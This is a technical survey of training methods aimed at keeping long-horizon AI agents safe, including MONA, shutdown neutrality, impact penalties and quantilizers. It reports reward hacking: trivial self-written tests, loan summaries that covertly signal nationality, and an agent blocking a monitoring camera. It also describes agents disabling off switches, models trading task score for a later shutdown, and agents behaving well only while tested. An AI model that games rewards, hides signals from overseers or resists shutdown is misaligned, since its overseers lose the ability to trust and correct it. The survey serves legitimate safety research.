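Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that could allow longer tasks. It targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers wouldn't want. They call a hack "multi-step" if it needs at least two steps that wouldn't succeed separately. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and it works as follows:

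1. The agent takes an action, such as writing tests for a computer program.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, rates how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. The training algorithm adds this rating to any immediate reward.
4. It uses only this sum to adjust how the agent chooses that action. Reward from later steps never flows back to earlier ones.

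Training therefore uses a γ of 0, and the overseer's rating replaces bγ/(1−γ) in the break-even rule. An overseer who rates a permanent gain of 1 per step at 999 would encourage the same drastic acts as a γ of 0.999. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the rating equals the true value of everything that follows under the best policy, MONA produces that policy. So the method lowers the break-even point only for gains that the overseer doesn't foresee or doesn't approve of.

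Researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it wrote a test that used a list already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on tests it hadn't written.

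In another environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an honest model can average at most 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored higher by learning to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it praised a Welsh applicant's finances but raised doubts about an English applicant with identical figures. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

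The last environment is a 4×4 grid in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. According to the released data in Heath (2026), *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the agent used this trick in 91.5% of episodes by the end of ordinary training. With MONA, it used the trick in 0% of episodes and did the intended task in 99.9%. An agent that started out using the trick every time also stopped after training with MONA.

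The ratings must not depend on what the action leads to. When Farquhar and colleagues rated each loan summary by the result of a frozen copy's decision, the model again learned to signal nationality. They warn that a prediction market could cause the same problem. Its traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the signalling.

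An agent trained with MONA can miss strategies that work for reasons its overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a move that top players first took for a blunder. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems. MONA also can't stop hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to its tests.

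Designers can choose an intermediate horizon by counting rewards for the next M steps and using approval for the rest. In the grid, a longer horizon usually improved performance and made the agent block the camera more often. This pattern does not always hold. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the short-sighted choice happens to lead somewhere better.

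MONA's best results in the grid used nearly ideal ratings, which real overseers can't provide. Heath replaced them with ratings from simple learned classifiers. The best such agent never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These experiments trained agents for hundreds of times less than the original ones and mostly used a single run per setting. An agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, so the lack of camera-blocking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

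### No preference about when to stop

Thornley suggests using the shutdown theorems to look for solutions, since an agent that reliably leaves its off switch alone must violate at least one of their conditions. Thornley's own proposal is to drop completeness, so that the agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. The agent can then be patient within a run without sacrificing more to control its off switch.

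Lacking a preference here means choosing at random. If the agent can finish in 50 steps or in 100, it should sometimes pick one and sometimes the other, then do the best work possible in that time. With some further conditions, this implies "neutrality", meaning that the agent never accepts worse results at each length to change the chance of a longer or shorter run. The most it would sacrifice to avoid shutdown therefore falls to zero.

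The condition doesn't lower the largest loss an agent will accept to change the world. Suppose a drastic act subtracts 50 from the agent's total and adds 1 at every later step, and every available run lasts at least 100 steps. The act raises the total at each run length, so an agent with these preferences still takes it. For the same reason, the condition itself doesn't stop the agent from creating other agents.

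Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward scheme to train such preferences. The agent faces the same situation many times in a row. On attempt i, its reward is

λ^(n − (i−1)/k) × (score / best possible score for that length),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, k is the number of available lengths, and n is how often the agent has already chosen this length. Dividing by the best possible score removes the advantage of longer runs. The factor in front rewards the agent for choosing lengths it has neglected. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, suppose the agent has chosen the long run seven times out of ten. The next long run earns 0.81 times its normal reward, and a short one earns 1.23 times.

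Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested the scheme on larger agents. They measured randomness on a scale from 0 (always choosing the same length) to 1 (choosing two lengths equally often). In new grid worlds where agents collected coins, agents with ordinary training scored 0, while those trained with the scheme scored about 0.75. Surprisingly, the agents trained with the scheme also collected 11 to 17% more of the coins available in the time they had chosen. Four language models fine-tuned with the scheme on written choices scored between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning.

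They then tested whether this made the models neutral. In one question, a model writing a legal brief has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which would give it a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, which would give it a 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model should refuse because its score would be lower whether shutdown came early or late. The table shows how often the models accepted lower scores to delay shutdown in such questions.

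| Model | Ordinary training | Same-length training | Ordinary training, small gain | Same-length training, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

These figures come from an October 2026 update, which Cullen and colleagues made after finding that the order of the options had partly driven some earlier results. The training clearly has an effect that random noise can't fully explain. Noise would push answers towards 50%, but two models fell below that when the gain was small. On the main test, though, every model paid in about two thirds of cases or more. The models also made only single written choices, which are little evidence of how an agent would act in the middle of a long task.

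Thorstad objects that the proposal makes agents much less useful. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin, and pressing a button extends it so that the agent can collect 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time and averages 50.5 coins. Even if the longer run yields a million coins, the agent still presses the button only half the time. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay their taxes because they will be better off with the money whether or not they are jailed, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

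This is a serious drawback when the agent controls how long it runs. It matters less if people decide how long it runs, because the agent does its best in whatever time it gets. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out the value of a longer run, and plan to test how well neutral agents do overall.

### Short training and lasting goals

All these methods work by changing what training rewards, but a model can still acquire goals that training never rewarded, as in Carlsmith's gold coins example. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model trained with MONA might pursue a multi-step hack for reasons of its own, for example because of a character its developers gave it.

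Developers may want a model to have goals that reach past the episode. Carlsmith gives the example of a lab that uses short conversations to train a model to be harmless. If a user asks for help with a bomb, the lab wants the model to refuse even if the bomb would go off ten years later. The lab also doesn't want a model doing a quick job for a customer to poison the next century's drinking water. A model that ignored everything after the conversation would have no reason to avoid either harm. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

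The training process may also reward long-term effects that its designers meant to exclude. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this with the test from the first section, where an agent chooses between 1 unit of reward today and 10 for tomorrow's agent. When they added an outer loop that compared several learners and copied the more successful ones, agents that would otherwise take the 1 unit sometimes learned to pass the reward on. The loop favours passing it on because an agent that always does so collects 90 units over ten days, compared with 10 for an agent that always takes the reward.

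The same could happen to MONA. If a company trains twenty models with short-sighted updates and keeps the one whose customers earned the most after a year, it selects for whatever raised those earnings, including tricks no overseer approved. Krueger and colleagues found that moving learners between copies of the environment removed the problem in their tests, because each learner no longer benefited from its own earlier influence. Companies can't easily do this with models they choose by real-world results.

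Thornley's condition may be easier to train reliably than good values, because the rule is simple and anyone can observe how long a run lasts. This is a hypothesis that Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested. If it is wrong, the agent will tend to violate the condition in the same unfamiliar situations where its other training fails, which is when people would most need the off switch.

### Work that needs a long horizon

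Companies want to raise next year's profits, so they have a reason to train agents that care about next year. Carlsmith doubts that the most important safety work requires such agents. An AI system can look for bugs, run short experiments or draft research papers, and people can judge each result within days.

Short-sighted systems may also help people reach distant goals. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally by the end of next year and doesn't know how. An AI system suggests one step at a time and optimises only the reward for its latest suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to invent them, the system's best strategy is to suggest steps that really lead to the goal. If the system can fool the person, it will produce plans that look good but don't work, which is bad but much less dangerous than plans to take over.

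This approach depends on people being able to check the steps, and some important tasks may be too hard to check. A user could also easily turn a short-sighted system into one that pursues long-term goals, by running it in a loop and asking at every turn for the action that will most increase profits in ten years. Carlsmith accepts both worries and expects many developers to train agents with long-term goals if the safer approach can't compete.

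Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues therefore propose legal limits in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They define a long-term planning agent as a system designed to prefer the plans it expects to serve a goal best over a long period. They want governments to ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and to control the resources needed to build them. They don't think safety tests can replace a ban. A capable agent may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, and if it can't tell the test from reality, the test itself may be dangerous.

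A ban on long-horizon agents would give up the work that only they could do, and it would have to apply to every competitor. Which systems it covers would also depend on what developers design them to do. It would cover an agent trained on the yearly profits of a business, but it would less clearly cover a question-answering model that a customer runs in a loop for a year, or a model that has picked up long-term goals by accident. Regulators could cover those cases by limiting the computing power that goes into any model, but that would also restrict powerful systems that have no long-term goals.

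## Safeguards that limit how far optimisation goes

Designers who need an agent with a long horizon can try to restrain its actions. They can penalise it for changing the world, cap what it can gain, have it choose among many good plans rather than always take the best one, or forbid some actions. Such a restraint is much less likely to hold if the agent will accept larger losses as its horizon grows.

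### A penalty has to grow with the horizon

Suppose an agent loses an extra P, once, when it makes a large change to the world. It will still make the change if

bγ/(1−γ) > C + P.

With b = 1 and C = 100, the penalty has to be at least 899 at γ = 0.999 and at least 9,899 at γ = 0.9999.

A penalty of at least b at every later step, for as long as the change lasts, deters the agent at any horizon, as with penalties for resisting shutdown. But the agent then needs a way to measure at each step how much it has changed the world.

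### Change compared with what?

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits this measurement into two choices: a baseline to compare the world with, and a measure of the distance from it. The paper's measure, relative reachability, is the average, over all possible states, of how much harder each state is for the agent to reach than it would be from the baseline. This average lies between 0 and 1 and is multiplied by a weight β to give the penalty. A simpler measure, which only checks whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

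They tested three baselines in small grid worlds.

| Baseline | Penalty for a lasting change | Behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | at every step | takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | at every step | saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, then puts it back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | once | neither |

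The third baseline, stepwise inaction, gives the best behaviour in these tests but is the weakest against a long horizon. Suppose an act puts 5% of states out of reach and β is 30, so the penalty is 1.5. A lasting gain of 0.1 per step outweighs a single penalty at any effective horizon above 16 steps, but never outweighs a penalty applied at every step. The repeated penalty also explains why the agent puts the vase back, since doing so ends the penalty.

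Using the second baseline and penalising only permanent losses of reachability comes close to solving both problems. Moving the vase is reversible, so the agent incurs no penalty and has no reason to put it back. This version did well in all three main tests, but in another test the agent disabled its off switch. Staying on keeps more states within reach, and the penalty didn't cover gains. When Krakovna and colleagues penalised gains as well, the agent left the switch alone but went back to breaking the vase.

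### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives each action the score

reward − λ × (total change in attainable value)/(total attainable value after doing nothing),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The other goals can be random. Breaking a machine gets in the way of many goals, so it probably gets in the way of the one the designers forgot to specify. In one test, five random goals were enough. Gains count as well as losses, which gives the agent a reason not to avoid shutdown.

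An agent with a model of its world passed all five grid-world tests, including one with an off switch. An agent without a model failed that test by disabling the switch. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch, so at γ = 0.996 the penalty before scaling was 1 instead of 250. The agent with a model compared the results of disabling the switch and then doing nothing for several steps with the results of doing nothing throughout.

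The division in the formula creates a problem for long horizons. As γ rises, the change in attainable value grows, but so does the value it is divided by. An act that destroys every other option therefore has a penalty of λ, however far ahead the agent looks. At the default settings, λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996, a permanent gain of 0.01 per step is worth 2.49, which is more than the penalty for any loss of options. The tests couldn't reveal this because their episodes lasted at most 20 steps. Raising λ doesn't help much. Because finishing the task ended the episode and removed every other option, the agent never finished when λ was above 1.

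*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) leaves out the division. If an act permanently changes the attainable reward for another goal by δ per step, the penalty is then λδγ/(1−γ), which grows with the horizon as fast as the gain does. If the agent uses the same γ to calculate the penalty and the gain, it refuses the act at every horizon when λδ is at least b, the gain per step.

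This version was tested in SafeLife, a set of games in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned reward for tasks such as removing red cells, and the side effect measured was damage to green cells, which didn't affect the reward. In the hardest task, the agent earned 11% more reward than an ordinary agent and caused 61% less damage. In another task it caused only a quarter less damage, and in a third it caused 37% less but also earned less reward. With a large λ, the agent stopped moving.

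In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise λ after harmful actions and lower it after safe ones, instead of keeping it fixed. They consider this method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A single disaster in a million steps barely changes the long-run rate of harm, which is what the method controls.

### Penalties in training language models

A similar scaling problem appears in the training of language models. GRPO, a common training method, has a model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt by how many standard deviations it is above or below the group's average. If one attempt in eight goes wrong, its score can't fall more than about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, however large the penalty. *TAP* (2026) reports an experiment with penalties four or eight times larger, in which most episodes in risky settings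 still ended in a violation and the agent rarely checked before it acted. The agent also kept learning not to check from groups in which nothing went wrong, because checking scored slightly lower.

A penalty can also discourage useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favours for one another that sometimes harmed an absent team. Penalising that harm reduced the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. *RLVP* (2026) describes the extreme case, an "inaction trap", in which training used a penalty and no reward for results, and task success fell to zero in every run.

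### Ceilings on utility

Diminishing returns may seem a gentler restraint, but it matters whether they apply within each period or to the whole sum.

Suppose the utility of each step lies between 0 and 1, however much the agent produces. A permanent gain of b still adds bγ/(1−γ), so the horizon multiplies it as before, but a one-time loss can now be at most 1. At γ = 0.999, a permanent gain of just over 0.001 is enough to justify lowering one step's utility from the best possible score to the worst. Limiting utility within each period can therefore make a catastrophe easier to justify. Logarithmic utility, as in the earlier public investment examples, avoids this because it has no lower limit.

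The limit can also apply to the whole sum, so that a discounted total of S has a utility of S/(S + 1,000). If the agent knows what each option leads to, this doesn't change its choices, because a higher total always has a higher utility. The agent accepts the same one-time losses as before, and the limit doesn't protect against a drastic act that is sure to work. The limit affects choices only under uncertainty, where it protects against long shots but has the drawbacks of bounded value described earlier.

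A hard cap on utility can also rule out some sure trades. If utility stops rising at a total of 500 and the agent is certain to earn 600 anyway, no refit is worth any loss, but agents are rarely certain of reaching a target.

### Making sure of the target

A machine whose only goal is to deliver 100 parts has a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. After making the parts, it might be 99.9% sure that it counted them correctly. It can still raise its chance of success by counting again, making spares or locking everyone out of the warehouse. If the objective doesn't measure the harm of locking people out, even the smallest improvement justifies doing so under that objective.

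An effort penalty of 0.001 for each further act makes the machine stop, because no act can raise its chance of success by more than that. The horizon matters again if the machine has to keep 100 parts in stock indefinitely. With a 0.1% chance of a shortage at each step, a permanent lock that prevents all shortages is worth 0.001γ/(1−γ), or about 10 at γ = 0.9999. That is ten thousand times what an act is worth when the machine has to succeed only once. Designers should therefore prefer goals that an agent can complete over goals that it has to maintain.

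A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold. It doesn't need to lock the warehouse, but its rule doesn't forbid it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) mentions the obvious objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because that is an effective way to reach the threshold. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* calls for designs that avoid utility functions altogether.

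### Balancing several targets

A homeostatic objective, like a body's regulation of its temperature, penalises too much as well as too little. A common form adds up squared distances from several targets:

score = −(x₁ − target₁)² − (x₂ − target₂)² − …

Squaring each level's distance from its target favours balance. If two levels are each 10 units from their targets, the total penalty is 200. Using 10 units of effort to correct one level completely reduces the penalty to 100, while using 5 on each reduces it to 50. If the distances were not squared, both plans would reduce the penalty to 10.

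Squaring also weakens the effect of the horizon. Suppose an agent can push a level D units off target for one step and thereby permanently correct an error of d units. This is worthwhile if D² < d²γ/(1−γ), or

D < d√(γ/(1−γ)).

With d = 1, the largest acceptable disturbance is about 10 units at γ = 0.99, 32 at γ = 0.999 and 100 at γ = 0.9999. A horizon a hundred times longer permits a disturbance only ten times larger. I think this improves substantially on a linear score, but the disturbance still has no fixed limit, and the formula protects only the levels that someone chose to include.

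The agent must also follow the objective. In BioBlue, language models lost points for exceeding a target and sometimes still went far past it.

### Quantilizers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random among good actions. It starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q.

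A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution. Expected harm can therefore rise by at most the same factor, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose the base distribution is what people would do, and they would choose some disastrous plan once in a million times. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth chooses it at most once in 100,000 times, while a maximiser always chooses it if it scores highest. MIRI explains that a quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximiser if building one is rare in the base distribution.

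The guarantee depends on sampling whole plans. A task with five steps and ten equally likely actions at each step has 100,000 possible plans. Suppose one of them is disastrous. If that plan scores highest, an agent that samples from the top tenth of plans chooses it once in 10,000 times, ten times as often as an agent that samples from all of them. An agent that samples from the top tenth of actions at each step has only one action to choose from. If those five actions make up the disastrous plan, the agent is certain to carry it out, which is a 100,000-fold increase.

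If the agent samples at each step, the worst-case factor over n steps is (1/q)ⁿ. To keep it to ten over 1,000 steps, the agent could discard only the worst 0.23% of actions at each step, which is barely different from imitating people. The problem is smaller when harm comes from separate actions rather than combinations of them. If people would take a disastrous action once in a million steps, they have about a 1% chance of taking it within 10,000 steps. An agent that samples from the top tenth at each step has at most about a 10% chance, as long as its earlier choices don't lead to situations where people would be more likely to take that action.

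*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when the guarantee is useful. Suppose the effects that the reward doesn't measure can only be harmful, and the demonstrations lose k to them on average. A quantilizer then loses at most k/q to them. With q = 0.1, its guaranteed performance beats plain imitation only if its measured reward is at least 9k higher. If the unmeasured effects can also be very good, a quantilizer has no such guarantee.

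Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. In one, the reward measured how far forward a walking robot leaned, and an optimiser learned to lean and fall over. Quantilizers did better than the optimiser on the true objective in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in the walking task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt and colleagues placed agents in a grid where one tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, while other tiles were worth 0.9. An ordinary learner spent almost all its time on the false tile. A quantilizing agent observed about the same reward but earned much more true reward, though its results varied widely.

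Developers already train language models to stay close to a base model, which a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* notes is similar to quantilising. The usual method penalises the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely the new model makes its outputs. This protects much less against rare disasters than quantilising does. Sampling from the top tenth of the base model's outputs has a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. Another policy with the same divergence could choose a one-in-a-million act about 20% of the time, because the average can stay low even when a few outputs become vastly more likely.

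### When patience favours caution

The break-even rule assumes that the agent must act now or never. If it can wait and learn more, a longer horizon can make it more cautious. Suppose an irreversible act has a 90% chance of adding b at every later step and a 10% chance of subtracting b at every later step, with no other cost. The expected gain per step is 0.9b − 0.1b, so acting now is worth

0.8 × bγ/(1−γ).

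If the agent will learn at the next step which case it is in, it can wait and then act only if the news is good. This is worth

0.9 × γ × bγ/(1−γ).

Waiting is better if 0.9γ > 0.8, that is, if γ > 0.889. The next table shows both values for b = 1 and the longest delay that still beats acting at once.

| γ | Act now | Wait one step | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | none |
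| 0.9 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 1 step |
| 0.99 | 79.2 | 88.2 | 11 steps |
| 0.999 | 799 | 898 | 117 steps |

A patient agent loses little by starting one step late but a great deal by making a permanent mistake. Arrow and the economist Anthony Fisher made this point about environmental damage in 1974. Developing a wild area may be irreversible, while preserving it leaves the choice open. Preservation therefore has extra value, which economists call option value, if better information is expected.

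In general, the agent waits if its effective horizon exceeds p/(1−p), the odds that the act is good, which are 9 to 1 in the example. An agent that is 99.9% sure the act is good will wait only if its horizon exceeds 999 steps, so overconfidence removes much of the protection. Waiting also doesn't help if the objective omits the harm, because the agent will learn that the act scores well and then go ahead.

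Delay isn't always possible or worthwhile. In this example, even a very patient agent should act at once if the opportunity has more than about an 11% chance of disappearing during the wait. A test that is right less than 90% of the time isn't worth any delay here, because even after a bad result the act would still be more likely to help than to harm. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, as when a species is dying out or a fire is spreading.

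### Fixed limits on irreversible acts

A designer can also forbid irreversible acts, regardless of their expected reward. The main advantage of a ban over a penalty is that it still applies whatever the estimate of b and however much γ increases.

Recent proposals apply this idea to AI agents that use software tools. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that developers declare in advance how reversible each tool's actions are. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that searches for a way to undo or compensate for each call, then scores the call from 0 to 1. A call with an exact inverse can score 1, one that the agent can only partly compensate for scores less, and one with effects outside the system scores 0. The system blocks calls that score below a threshold. It also adds up losses over a sequence of calls, which makes it harder for an agent to avoid being blocked by splitting a large action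 into small calls.

Other filters limit the probability of harm. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes one that keeps the chance of an unsafe outcome in a bounded task below a chosen ceiling, with a stated level of confidence, whichever model controls the agent. The more tasks the agent will do, the lower the ceiling has to be. If each task carries a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one unsafe outcome in 1,000 independent tasks is 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a ceiling of about 0.001% per task.

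All such limits also block some good acts. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent forbidden to make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. A ban can also forgo more reward as the horizon grows. At γ = 0.999, an agent that refuses a harmless refit that loses 50 reward immediately and adds 1 on each later step forgoes a net gain of 949. The agent would gain the same amount by finding a version of the refit that the filter wrongly classifies as reversible, so a longer horizon also makes such errors more valuable to the agent.

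Designers can reduce the harm by letting the agent propose irreversible acts and requiring human approval before it carries them out. This works when people can judge the proposal and have time to do so. For example, a patient with a gangrenous arm may die if the surgeon has to wait a day for permission to amputate.
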